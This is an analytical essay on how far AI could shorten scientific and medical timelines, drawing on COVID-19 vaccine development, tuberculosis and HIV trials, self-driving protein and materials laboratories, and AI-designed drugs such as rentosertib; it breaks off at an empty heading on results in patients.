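The mRNA technology took longer to develop. Companies and other organisations had pursued mRNA vaccines for over two decades (King, 2024, *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*). The molecule was unstable, provoked unwanted immune reactions and was hard to deliver into the right cells. Researchers overcame these problems by modifying one of its building blocks and wrapping the molecule in tiny particles of fat. King writes that the final formulation arrived "just in time" for the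 pandemic.

In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) looked for government grants, going back to January 1985, behind four innovations that the vaccines depended on. Moderna's vaccine was authorised almost 36 years after that date. The human trials and FDA review take up 81% of the 342-day timeline but only 2% of those 36 years.

Of the $31.9 billion in public investment that the study found, the government spent only $337 million before the pandemic, according to CIDRAP's *35 years of US investment in research led to development of mRNA*, a news report on the study. About 1% of the money was therefore spent over about 97% of the 36 years. The comparison is uneven, because most of the later spending bought doses, but it suggests that more money could have sped up the early research.

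Grant records don't show how much of those 35 years was spent thinking. If it was about half, as in the eight projects surveyed by Hebenstreit and colleagues, instant thinking would have made the whole path about twice as fast. This is a rough guess, because those projects were much shorter and the early mRNA work may have stood idle for long periods, but it is well above the factor of 1.09 for the pandemic year. The lower figure applies when the science already exists and someone needs a product from it, and the higher one applies when researchers must also work out the science.

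### Four ways of saving time

In 2015, Hanney and colleagues drew on seven histories to identify four ways of shortening the path from research to use: more resources, parallel work, starting at risk and better processes. In *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020), Hanney, Wooding and colleagues applied these to the COVID-19 vaccines while the trials were still under way.

COVID-19 projects received money at points when they would normally have had to look for it. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, paid for Moderna's first batch before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and a US government agency helped fund the later trials and expand manufacturing. Ethics committees and regulators also put COVID-19 projects ahead of others. AI could relieve a shortage of analysts or reviewers, but it doesn't supply the money for a 30,000-person trial or the authority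 to prioritize one project over another.

Parallel work probably saved the most time. Moderna's phase 1 trial was to follow its volunteers for 12 months after their second dose. If the company had waited for even the first volunteer to finish before starting phase 2, that trial would have begun in April 2021, almost four months after the vaccine was authorised. Instead, phase 2 began 74 days after the first injection. Phase 3 began 59 days later, only two weeks after Moderna had published phase 1 results through day 57.

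Other developers also overlapped stages. According to *Accelerating vaccine trials* (Humphreys and Eaton, 2021), Pfizer and BioNTech ran phases 1 and 2 in parallel from late April 2020, and phases 2 and 3 in parallel three months later. Their trials took eight months, while a new vaccine usually takes five to ten years to develop and approve. At Oxford University, researchers got ethical approval for their human trial while animal tests were still running. AI could help plan overlapping trials and prepare the paperwork for several stages at once. But a company also needs regulators' permission to overlap stages, and enough money to pay for the next stage before it knows whether the last one succeeded.

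Starting a step before the previous one has finished can risk either money or people's safety. Companies usually wait for the results of one trial before paying for the next, larger one, because most candidates fail. About 90% or more of vaccine candidates never reach the market. Suppose a company spends $300 million preparing a factory for each candidate before the trials are over. If one candidate in ten succeeds, the company spends $3 billion on factories for each successful vaccine. If better prediction raised the success rate to one in two, it would spend $600 million. Better thinking could therefore make starting early affordable even in ordinary times, which would save far more time than designing the vaccine faster.

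Developers need a regulator's consent to take risks with safety. Hanney and colleagues report that Moderna initially skipped one stage of animal testing before the human trial. The researchers already had evidence that the vaccine produced an immune response in mice, as Corbett and colleagues describe. Regulators agreed that developers needed some animal data before phase 1, but did not always have to show first that vaccinated animals resisted infection. If an AI system predicted side effects well, regulators might eventually ask for less animal data, but they would need evidence that its predictions were reliable.

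AI could help most directly by improving processes. During the pandemic, scientists shared findings on conference calls without first writing papers, and regulators met developers often and accepted parts of an application as they became ready. AI could draft those documents and check the data as they came in. Regulators would still have to agree to read applications in parts, which doesn't require software.

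Hanney and colleagues added a fifth way of saving time: technologies, such as mRNA, that developers can adapt to many diseases. Corbett and colleagues note that producing the cell lines and purified protein for a conventional protein vaccine typically takes more than a year, compared with weeks for vaccines made from genetic material. AI could help with research into such technologies, but that research must happen before the emergency.

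CEPI has estimated that a pandemic vaccine would take at least 250 days with current practices, and has set a goal of 100, according to King. A two-dose trial like Moderna's needs 28 days between doses and, under the FDA's 2020 rule, two months of follow-up. That takes about 89 days even if everyone enrols on the first day, which would leave only about 11 days for everything else. Meeting the goal with such a vaccine would therefore require regulators to accept different evidence, however fast design and manufacturing became.

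### What manufacturing added

Making and testing Moderna's first batch took 42 days, 21 times as long as designing the vaccine. Manufacturing for the general public added no time before authorisation because Moderna expanded production during the trials. Waiting for the results first would have added months.

King finds that manufacturing, and the evidence about it that regulators require, delayed almost every vaccine he reviewed. By the end of 2021, 32 COVID-19 vaccines had authorisation from at least one regulator, but only five were available early enough and in large enough quantities to substantially affect the number of deaths worldwide.

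The American company Novavax had a candidate by 8 April 2020, less than three months after Moderna. Novavax had never brought a vaccine to market and had sold its only factory in 2019, so it relied on other manufacturers around the world. Yields and purity varied between their plants. Novavax announced in June 2021 that its vaccine was about 90% effective, but the European Union did not authorise it until December, or the United States until July 2022. Moderna went from its first efficacy data to US authorisation in about six weeks.

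A better understanding of the production process might have shortened Novavax's delay, and AI could help provide it. Other problems were more practical. Contamination at a Maryland plant forced Johnson & Johnson to discard 75 million doses. Moderna's manufacturing partners struggled to find enough skilled workers, which delayed some European deliveries. Pfizer had no time to develop a larger mixer, so it avoided that common problem by running many small ones side by side.

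Counting only the time to authorisation also leaves out the delay in getting vaccines to people. By February 2022, more than a year after the first vaccines were authorised, only about 11% of people in low-income countries had received a dose. Export bans and a lack of local factories contributed to that delay.

### HIV drugs and a treatment for one infant

Regulators had changed their requirements in an emergency before. Hanney and colleagues cite research showing that HIV drugs had the shortest phase 3 and overall development times, because companies could apply for approval without completing large human trials. The regulator accepted more uncertainty because the disease was deadly and patients were demanding treatment.

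The first HIV drug, AZT, won US approval in March 1987, less than two years after a patient first received it. The main trial had 282 participants and stopped early, after 19 people on the placebo had died compared with one on AZT. Regulatory flexibility was only part of the reason for the speed. The small trial was enough partly because deaths were common and the drug's short-term effect was large. Chemists had already made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer drug, so it was available for testing as soon as scientists had identified the virus.

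A more recent emergency involved a single patient, KJ Muldoon, who was born in Philadelphia in August 2024 with a rare genetic disease that prevents the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood. The disease kills about half of affected babies. Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and their colleagues designed a gene-editing treatment for KJ's particular mutation, tested it in cells and animals, and gave him the first dose in February 2025. The work took about six months, and the FDA took only a week to allow the treatment. Afterwards, KJ could eat more protein and needed less medication.

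The researchers had spent years developing similar gene editors, and they delivered this one as mRNA in fat particles, much as the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines are delivered. The FDA had given them permission to treat one child, which requires far less evidence than approval to sell a drug, so they had no participants to recruit and no comparison group to follow. With no need for the usual years of trials, they spent nearly the whole six months designing, making and testing the treatment. Faster design and better prediction would therefore matter much more for treatments like this than for drugs that need those trials, if regulators keep allowing them one patient at a time.

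### Five and a half years between trials

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it has never attracted comparable urgency or money. In September 2018 researchers published phase 2 results for M72/AS01E, a vaccine developed by the drug company GSK. The vaccine roughly halved cases of lung tuberculosis among adults in Kenya, South Africa and Zambia who already carried the bacterium. The phase 3 trial began in March 2024, five and a half years later. The average gap for ordinary drugs in the Tufts data was 17 months.

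In January 2020 GSK licensed the vaccine to the Gates Medical Research Institute, a non-profit developer, instead of running the phase 3 trial itself. In June 2023 the Gates Foundation and the British charity Wellcome announced $550 million for the trial. Most of the people who need the vaccine live in poorer countries, so a company could expect little profit from it. Some of the interval was spent preparing the trial, but much of it was spent waiting for money and for an organisation willing to take on the project.

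Funders had a scientific reason to hesitate. The final phase 2 results, published in 2019, rested on only 39 cases of tuberculosis in three years. The estimated protection was about 50%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 74%. A model that could predict more accurately whether the vaccine worked might have brought in the money sooner, but faster analysis of the same 39 cases would not have, because the uncertainty came from the small number of cases.

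### Why COVID-19 was a favourable case

Tuberculosis also shows how much high infection rates sped up the COVID-19 vaccine trials. Moderna's final analysis required 151 cases among the participants. According to the FDA, the trial had 95 by 7 November and 196 by 21 November, an increase of 101 in two weeks. If infections had been ten times rarer, those 101 cases would have taken about 20 weeks to accumulate.

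About 0.5% of the placebo group in the tuberculosis trial fell ill each year. At that rate, a trial of a 50% effective tuberculosis vaccine with about 28,000 people, as many as in Moderna's main analysis, would need almost a year and a half to reach 151 cases. A larger trial would collect the cases sooner, but neither more money nor cooperative regulators could make participants fall ill at a faster rate.

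Moving resources to COVID-19 also took them from research on other diseases, though Hanney and colleagues point out that the loss was smaller than it would normally be because lockdowns had already closed many laboratories. Vaccine projects still competed with one another. Novavax lost its place at a US factory when the government needed it for other COVID-19 vaccines. Not every project can have priority. AI could shorten queues of documents waiting to be read, but factories and trial volunteers would remain scarce.

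Moderna's timeline is also one of the fastest results from a very large field. Within two years, developers were working on 369 COVID-19 vaccine candidates. With that many attempts, the first success should come much sooner than it would for a typical project. Many candidates could still have failed together, because most were based on the spike protein or parts of it. Earlier work on SARS and MERS had given researchers good reason to choose that target, and they turned out to be right.

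Scientists isolated HIV in 1983, and governments and charities spent heavily on vaccine research, but there was still no HIV vaccine when the COVID-19 vaccines arrived in 2020. HIV mutates rapidly, and researchers had not found a vaccine design that reliably protected people against its many variants. Even if companies had built factories in advance and regulators had promised a review within days, researchers still would not have known what to put in the vaccine.

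## Laboratory experiments: protein engineering and materials work with and without automation

Moderna designed its vaccine in two days because researchers already knew which two amino acids to change. Protein engineers usually don't know this in advance. They make a batch of altered proteins, test them and use the results to choose the next batch, much as drug chemists do. Several groups now run these rounds in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. Because software replaces the researchers' thinking between rounds, these laboratories show how much time the physical work and waiting still take.

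A self-driving laboratory can save time by doing each experiment faster, running more in parallel, or choosing experiments better so that fewer are needed. Published speedup figures often combine these gains.

### One round of protein engineering

Suppose a team wants an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, to survive higher temperatures. It chooses altered versions of the enzyme, called variants, and orders or builds DNA that encodes them. Bacteria take up the DNA and make the proteins. The team then breaks the cells open, purifies the proteins, measures how well each variant works and analyses the results. For proteins meant to bind a target, getting from a chosen sequence to a measurement takes three to six weeks, according to *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026).

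| Step | Typical duration | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the variants | Comes before the three to six weeks | Thinking |
| Order DNA | Depends on the supplier | Waiting |
| Assemble the gene and put it into bacteria | A few hours, then a night for colonies to grow | Experiment |
| Grow the chosen colonies and extract their DNA | Another night | Experiment |
| Make the protein in fresh bacteria | A night for a starter culture, then a day and a night | Experiment |
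| Purify the protein | Hours | Experiment |
| Measure it | About 3 hours for heat tolerance | Experiment |
| Analyse the results | Comes after the three to six weeks | Thinking |

The overnight steps come from the written protocols of two groups whose automated systems are described below. These steps add up to about four nights, so bacterial growth explains only a small part of the three to six weeks. The rest must be spent on DNA synthesis and delivery, bench work, checks, repeating failed steps, and waiting for someone to be free to start the next step.

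If a team spends one week analysing results and choosing variants, then four weeks on laboratory work, reducing the thinking time to zero would make each round 1.25 times as fast. Cutting the laboratory work to one week instead would make each round 2.5 times as fast.

### SAMPLE: eight days of experiments in six months

Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024), in *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, describe a system called SAMPLE, which they used to search for more heat-tolerant glycoside hydrolases, enzymes that break down sugar chains. They bought 34 gene fragments in advance, which robots could join into 1,352 different enzymes, so they didn't have to order new DNA in every round. They also avoided growing bacteria by adding each gene to a cell extract that makes protein in a test tube. Joining the fragments took about an hour, copying the gene another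 hour, making the protein three hours and testing it three more. With handling, a round took 9 hours.

Most of this reduction came from biochemical shortcuts that people working by hand could also use. The robots' advantage was that they could repeat the procedure without a person at the bench.

The software gave each untested enzyme a score:

score = chance that the enzyme works × (predicted heat tolerance + uncertainty)

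The software measured each enzyme's predicted heat tolerance from the lowest prediction among the candidates, added the uncertainty, and multiplied the sum by the enzyme's chance of working. An enzyme predicted to be 8 °C above the lowest, with an uncertainty of 1 °C and a 90% chance of working, scored 8.1. One predicted to be 5 °C above, with an uncertainty of 6 °C and a 50% chance of working, scored 5.5. Adding the uncertainty made the software try unfamiliar enzymes, and multiplying by the chance of working steered it away from enzymes likely to fail, which would have provided no data on heat tolerance.

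Four copies of the software started from the same six natural enzymes, and each tested three enzymes per round. After 20 rounds, all four had found enzymes at least 12 °C more heat-tolerant than the natural ones. When the researchers checked the top enzymes by standard manual methods, the gains were smaller, nearly 10 °C for the best two.

The 20 rounds took just under six months at a commercial "cloud" laboratory, which customers control remotely. Each round there took 10 hours, spread over two days. In the table, six months is 182 days, and the last row is calculated by subtraction.

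| Part of the six months | Days | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots running the protocol, 20 rounds of 10 hours | 8 | Experiment |
| A single pause caused by shipping delays | 76 | Waiting |
| Gaps between half-rounds, downtime, robot faults and restocking | 98 | Mostly waiting |

Experiments therefore filled less than 5% of the calendar. Rapp and colleagues estimate that 20 rounds would take two months with better planning, or one to two weeks if the robots ran continuously. The two-month estimate leaves little slack, since 20 rounds at two working days each take eight weeks. Finishing in two weeks would require the laboratory to operate overnight and never run out of supplies.

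Faster thinking would have saved almost nothing in the campaign as it happened. If a person had needed a day to choose the enzymes for each round, that would have added 20 days to six months, or about 11%. The same 20 days would have made a continuous eight-day campaign three and a half times as long, so instant decisions become valuable once the other delays are gone.

Rapp and colleagues estimate that people would need 6 to 12 months for similar work. From this, Hebenstreit and colleagues calculated speedups of 1 to 2 times for the actual campaign, 3 to 6 times for the better-planned one and roughly 15 to 50 times for continuous operation. All three speedups depend on that estimate, and only the first uses a duration achieved in practice.

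The number of rounds also varied. One copy of the software found heat-tolerant enzymes by round 7, while another took until round 17, because small errors in measuring the six starting enzymes had sent the copies in different directions. Running four copies in parallel and stopping at the first success would have saved ten rounds compared with relying on the slowest one, so parallel work can make up for bad luck as well as for slow experiments.

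Choosing which enzymes to test reduced the number of measurements needed in a simulation the researchers ran before the campaign, using older data from another enzyme family. Their method needed 26 measurements on average, three to four times fewer than random choice. But they concede that 1,352 enzymes is a small number, and that some assays could test them all. At 90 enzymes per plate, that would take about 15 plates in a single round, with no need to choose among them.

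### Four rounds in four weeks

Singh, Lane and colleagues, in *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (2025), still used bacteria but automated the work around them. Their robots at the University of Illinois complete a full round within seven days, including the overnight growth steps. In four weeks they ran four rounds on each of two enzymes, testing 446 variants of one and 448 of the other.

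The first enzyme transfers small chemical groups. The best variant was about 16 times as active as the original at transferring an ethyl group, and a different variant preferred the desired ingredient about 90 times as strongly. The second enzyme, a phytase, releases phosphate from plant material in animal feed but works poorly at neutral pH. Its best variant was 26 times as active at that pH.

The Illinois team worked faster partly because it skipped sequencing during the campaign. Researchers normally send altered genes away for sequencing before they test the proteins, but the team had improved its method until about 95% of sampled variants carried the right change. It also designed each new variant by adding one change to an earlier one, so it could reuse short pieces of DNA it already had and rarely needed to order more. Both changes removed delays from every round without requiring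 faster robots.

The rounds were also large, with 180 variants in the first and about 90 in each of the others. Testing 446 variants three at a time, as each copy of SAMPLE's software did, would have taken 149 rounds, or nearly three years at seven days each. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of parallel testing, because software that gets results after every three variants can learn more from each test. In simulations, Rapp and colleagues found a slight benefit from small batches.

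One comparison shows how much the choice of variants mattered. In the third round on the first enzyme, none of the 90 variants the software picked built on the best double change from round two, although building on the current best is the obvious strategy. The researchers also tested 36 variants that did. Only 4 of those 36 clearly beat the best single change, compared with 74 of the software's 90. But the software's scores correlated only weakly with the measurements overall, so it was useful for finding a promising group of variants to test but could not have replaced the tests.

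Other platforms reportedly work at similar speeds. *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* reports that one called PLMeAE ran several rounds of enzyme optimisation in 10 days, and that traditional methods could take many months. Another platform needed three rounds to find a DNA-copying enzyme that cut sequencing errors by 37% compared with a commercial one. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026), who describe this case in *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, caution that the literature strongly favours successful campaigns. They also find that even the most advanced platforms need some human help with setup, error handling and validation.

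### Thousands of mixtures at a time

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger trial. They used GPT-5 to improve the recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, the test-tube method SAMPLE relies on. The protein stayed the same. GPT-5 chose the amounts of salts, sugars, energy sources and other ingredients, and Ginkgo's robots mixed and measured them. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram. The previous record was $698.

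The trial took six rounds over six months and used 480 plates to test 29,527 mixtures. Each mixture normally incubated for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. If all the plates in a round had incubated at once, six 20-hour incubations would have taken five days. The trial therefore gained mainly from running mixtures in parallel, while each measurement took as long as before.

Going by the account of the first rounds, some of the remaining months seem to have gone to reducing variation in the results and finding ingredients. The robots dispensed some liquids imprecisely, and identical mixtures gave results that varied by more than 40%. Staff changed the stock solutions, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. People also had to find suppliers for the new ingredients GPT-5 proposed. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale, so they went untested.

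The last three rounds took only two months, and the biggest improvement came at the start of that period. By then, GPT-5 had gained access to the internet, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, and Ginkgo had improved the cell extract and the DNA. Because these changes came together, and the trial had no comparison group in which a person or a simpler program chose the mixtures, the results cannot show how many experiments GPT-5's reasoning saved.

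### A shorter round with a simpler molecule

Google researchers shortened the round by replacing proteins with aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a target. The DNA is the finished product, so nobody has to put it into cells or make and purify a protein. Cutts and colleagues report that a round takes about 10 days, including synthesis and delivery of the DNA, compared with three to six weeks for proteins. That is two to four times as fast, but it only helps if an aptamer can do the job.

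AI agents designed aptamers for two targets, with a budget of about 1,000 designs per round. For the blood-clotting protein thrombin, the share of new designs that bound the target rose from 0% in the first round to 26% in the second and 42% in the third. For myoglobin, a muscle protein, it went from 10% to 4% to 34%. The second-round drop came partly from designs that stuck to almost everything, which the agents discovered from control measurements and then changed their approach. The wholly new thrombin binders still bound only weakly, and the strongest thrombin binders were modified versions of known aptamers.

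For this kind of molecule, these laboratory rounds supplied information that no available model had. The researchers tested 12 computational scores on the third-round myoglobin designs, measuring how often each ranked a random binder above a random non-binder. Ten of the scores did so between 36% and 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other two reached 73% and 76%, but they measured only how well the DNA folds and did not account for the target.

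| System | Time for one round | Tests per round | Evidence that it needed fewer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE (Rapp and colleagues) | 9–10 hours of robot work | 3 for each copy of the software | 3 to 4 times fewer than random choice, in simulation |
| Illinois (Singh and colleagues) | Up to 7 days | 90 to 180 variants | 82% of picks improved, against 11% for the obvious strategy |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo (Smith, Wong and colleagues) | About a month on average | 1,656 to 7,809 mixtures | No comparison |
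| Google (Cutts and colleagues) | About 10 days | About 1,000 aptamers | Success rates rose after feedback |

### Materials: mixing, heating and identifying

To make a new ceramic or battery material, chemists typically weigh and mix powders, heat them in a furnace for hours, let them cool, and grind the product. They then use X-rays to see which crystals have formed. If the result is wrong, they change the ingredients or the temperature and start again. Heating and cooling are experiment time, interpreting the X-ray pattern is thinking time, and samples may wait for a furnace or an instrument at any stage.

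The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automated this loop in 2023. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how it combined computer predictions of stable compounds, recipes learned from published papers, robots and automated X-ray analysis. Szymanski and colleagues reported that the lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days of continuous operation. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of the 41, and the software found recipes for the other six by learning from its own failures. The closed loop therefore accounted for a small part of the result, and most of the speed came from robots working around the clock on recipes the system already had.

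Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the products one by one and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions had assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but elements often share positions. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. They also found the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. The A-Lab's leaders replied that they had set out to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that people could analyse the patterns more carefully.

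The objection applies to the A-Lab's reported speed as well as the novelty of its compounds. The lab averaged more than two successes a day if the task ends when a powder comes out of the furnace, but the 17 days leave out the slowest step if chemists must also agree that a compound is new. Analysis was the weak point, so better thinking could have helped, although more by making the conclusions correct than by reaching them sooner.

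CAMEO, a closed-loop materials laboratory covered in *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), searched 177 ready-made samples for a better optical-memory material. It found one after 19 rounds of measurement, in about 10 hours. Its developers estimated that measuring every sample would have taken 90 hours. The measurements were no faster than before and did not run in parallel, so the ninefold gain came almost entirely from skipping samples. These times do not include making the samples.

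### Testing the headline factors

Researchers who compare self-driving laboratories usually count experiments instead of days:

acceleration = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the laboratory needs

An acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number a self-driving lab needs to reach the same result. Adesiji and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, collected these factors from the literature and found a median of 6. The reference method often chooses experiments at random or on a regular grid. A skilled chemist would probably do better than either, so the gain over ordinary practice is probably smaller.

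This factor is also a poor measure of calendar time saved unless the experiments run one after another. Suppose random choice needs 120 four-hour experiments and the software needs 20, which gives a factor of 6. A laboratory that can run only one experiment at a time would finish in 80 hours with the software instead of 480. But randomly chosen experiments don't depend on each other's results, so a laboratory with room for 120 at once could finish them all in four hours, while software that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment would still take 80. Choosing experiments well saves the most time when they are expensive or equipment is scarce.

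Other speedup figures compare time but combine several gains. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry laboratory that ran 688 experiments in eight days. At half a day each, one person would have needed 344 days, so they put the speedup at about 40 times. The system handled 16 samples in parallel, so it ran 43 batches, one every 4.5 hours. If half a day means four working hours, each batch took slightly longer than one manual experiment. The exact speedup, 344 days divided by eight, is 43 times. Running samples in parallel contributed a factor of 16, and working day and night contributed the remaining factor of 2.7. A person who could also prepare 16 samples in half a day would have been only 2.7 times slower.

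Some laboratories speed up single steps. In another example, sintering (heating a powder until it fuses) took 10 minutes instead of 2 to 6 hours, which is 12 to 36 times faster. How much this helps depends on how long the rest of the round takes. If sintering takes 4 hours and everything else takes 20, the faster furnace shortens the round from 24 hours to just over 20, making it about 1.2 times faster.

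A third example is a robot that picks 2,000 bacterial colonies an hour, more than 20 times the manual rate, though the colonies grow no faster. *Protein engineering*, a status report on the field by Singh and Zhao, notes that some robotic systems analyse tens of thousands of samples a day. These figures measure throughput, so a project with a long series of tests, each depending on the last, may hardly benefit.

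Hebenstreit and colleagues relied on reports of this kind when they set a ceiling of 25 on the speedup for physical research tasks. The examples show that speedups of this size are possible for particular steps or large batches, but not that a whole chain of experiments can finish 25 times faster.

### Setting up the laboratory

Reported speedups usually leave out the time spent building and programming the system. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LabApprentice*, note that people must still program most procedures in advance, and that developing one mobile-robot workflow took more than a year. If, for example, setup takes a year and each project then takes two months instead of eight, the laboratory needs two projects to make up the lost time.

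AI could shorten this stage considerably, because much of it is thinking. Xu and colleagues let an AI agent write and reuse its own programs for a robot arm. Pouring a set weight of liquid took 21 minutes on the first attempt and under 9 on the third, even though the target and the position of the cup had changed. Across the repeated tasks, the combined time for reasoning, programming and robot movement fell by 22% to 59%, mostly because the agent had less to work out. The agent then combined the stored programs to make and test a conductive gel in four hours, including two hours of heating that no program could shorten.

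These were simple tasks, and a person was on hand to refill containers and change cables. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which an automated chemistry laboratory received 607 AI-planned procedures, and experts judged only about a quarter of them executable. Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than in a document, since a wrong command can break an instrument or waste a scarce sample. Laboratories therefore have a reason to keep people checking, which adds waiting.

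Developing new measurements is another obstacle. Rapp and colleagues call the assay the greatest barrier to using SAMPLE for a different protein function, because their robots could only read colour or fluorescence. Someone has to invent a test that robots can run and that tracks the property people care about, and inventing it may take longer than the campaign itself.

### After the loop closes

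A laboratory that designs faster also needs supplies faster. SAMPLE lost more time to one late shipment than its robots spent on all their experiments. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that as AI makes ideas easy to generate, the backlog will move to the laboratory bench unless investment in equipment keeps up. Models can already predict millions of crystals, but someone still has to make each one and confirm its structure. Better ranking would put the most promising crystals first, but it wouldn't make any furnace available sooner.

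Results from small automated tests may not hold at a different scale. The cheapest recipe in the OpenAI and Ginkgo trial made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in two-millilitre tubes, where staff ran the tests by hand, but only 0.29 in the small wells where robots had done the screening, probably because the wells let in less oxygen. Another recipe did best overall, making as much protein in the tubes and more than twice as much in the wells. When staff tried one of the top recipes on 12 other proteins, only six appeared in clearly visible amounts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the single test protein and the sensitivity to oxygen among the study's limits.

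The Illinois phytase had a similar problem. During screening, the samples contained a chemical mix that protects proteins from being broken down. After purifying the best variants, the researchers noticed that they were highly active only when one ingredient of that mix was present. An animal's gut does not contain that ingredient, so a phytase for animal feed might need more rounds under realistic conditions. Singh and colleagues quote a saying in the field, "You get what you screen for". Better thinking at the start could have caught this by prompting a test without the ingredient.

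A useful enzyme must then be produced in large tanks and tested for safety, and a structural material must be tested for how it ages. These stages are long compared with the search. Suppose a new alloy takes 15 years to reach the market, including two to find its composition. A self-driving laboratory that found the composition in two months would cut the total to just over 13 years. Making the search 12 times faster would therefore make the whole process only 1.14 times faster. The laboratory could save more time if it also identified early which alloys are hard to cast or likely to crack. The developers of titanium aluminides discovered such problems only after years of work. But robots would then have to test manufacturing and durability during the search, and durability tests are among the slowest experiments.

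## Observation of AI in drug companies: what faster design has changed so far

Drug companies have used AI to design molecules for long enough that we can see how much time this saves over a whole project. The best-documented case is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI program to choose the drug's target and another to design the molecule. The target, TNIK, is an enzyme involved in scarring, and earlier developers of IPF drugs had largely passed it over.

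### One AI-designed drug from target to approval

Insilico Medicine identified TNIK at the end of 2019, according to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). It then reportedly took 18 months to reach a preclinical candidate, the molecule that a company takes into safety tests before human trials. Insilico Medicine (2026) says this step takes it 12 to 18 months on average, with 60 to 200 molecules made and tested per project, and that traditional early discovery takes 2.5 to 4 years.

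Phase 2 began in China in April 2023, according to the biotechnology news report *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* (GEN). On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first phase 3 patient had received the drug. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The company has scheduled four years, and the later dates in the table come from that schedule.

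| Stage | Dates | Months | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to preclinical candidate | End of 2019 to about mid-2021 | 18 | Thinking and experiment |
| Safety tests, phase 1 and preparing phase 2 | Mid-2021 to April 2023 | 21 | Mostly experiment |
| Phase 2 and preparing phase 3 | April 2023 to September 2026 | 41 | Experiment and waiting |
| Enrolling phase 3 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | Waiting |
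| Treating the last patients and analysing the results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 | Mostly experiment |
| Preparing the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 | Thinking |
| Regulatory review | March to September 2030 | 6 | Waiting |

The whole path would take 128 months. If the first step had taken the traditional 2.5 to 4 years, the whole path would have taken 140 to 158 months. Faster design therefore saved between 9% and 19% of the total time, an acceleration factor of 1.09 to 1.23. In the Eli Lilly model described earlier, the same step takes four and a half years, which would raise the factor to 1.28. Even if AI had produced the molecule instantly, the path would take 110 months.

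Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that once a project has its candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". For phase 3, for example, the company expects to need about 50 sites to enrol 320 patients. Over 26 months, each site would enrol one patient every four months. If each site enrolled at the same rate, doubling the number of sites would save 13 months, slightly more than the lower estimate of the time saved by faster design.

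The gap before phase 3 was also long. Patients in phase 2 took the drug for only 12 weeks, and GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* describes how, by late 2024, the company had its first results and was planning a larger trial. It then took almost two years for the first phase 3 patient to receive the drug, compared with the Tufts average of 17 months for ordinary drugs.

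AI may have saved more time by picking TNIK as the target. If nobody else would have tried it for another ten years, the drug will arrive about ten years earlier, and most of the saving will be unpursued time. Nobody can measure a delay that didn't happen, and the saving matters only if the drug works.

### Savings of about a year at large companies

In November 2026 Reuters reported that AI had cut the time to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic by as much as half at some of the world's largest drug companies. The figures come from the companies' own scientists. *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of the story, reports that Novartis used to take three years on average to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, and now takes between 18 months and two years.

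Novo Nordisk said it used to need about eight design-make-test cycles of eight weeks each and now needs three cycles of four weeks. That cuts the total from 64 weeks to 12, saving a year. Shorter cycles alone would have cut it to 32 weeks and fewer cycles alone to 24, so having fewer cycles contributed slightly more. These figures don't show whether the molecules work as well in people as those from the longer process.

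Sanofi saved at least a year on its asthma drug lunsekimig by using AI to get from early biology to decisions about the trials, which let it skip a dose-selection study. Skipping a study saves the time needed for enrolment, follow-up and analysis, so this kind of saving could become larger than any saving in the design stage.

The Lilly model allows 13.5 years from target to approval. Saving one year, about 7% of that time, would make a project 1.08 times as fast. A project that saved 18 months on design, like the fastest at Novartis, and also skipped a one-year study would be 1.23 times as fast.

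The reported halving may not be typical yet. Sanofi's head of computational research expects AI to cut early discovery by 20% to 25% within two years, and perhaps by half within five. He also said it could take some time to extend the gains beyond the diseases on which Sanofi has the most data. If companies began with their best-documented diseases, the first results will look better than later ones.

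Faster design has not yet greatly increased the number of new drugs entering trials. Researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier, a growth rate of roughly 16% a year. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who worked on the count, expects a sharp rise over the next three years. He doesn't expect these drugs to win approval any sooner, because trials and regulators will still delay them.

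### Results in patients

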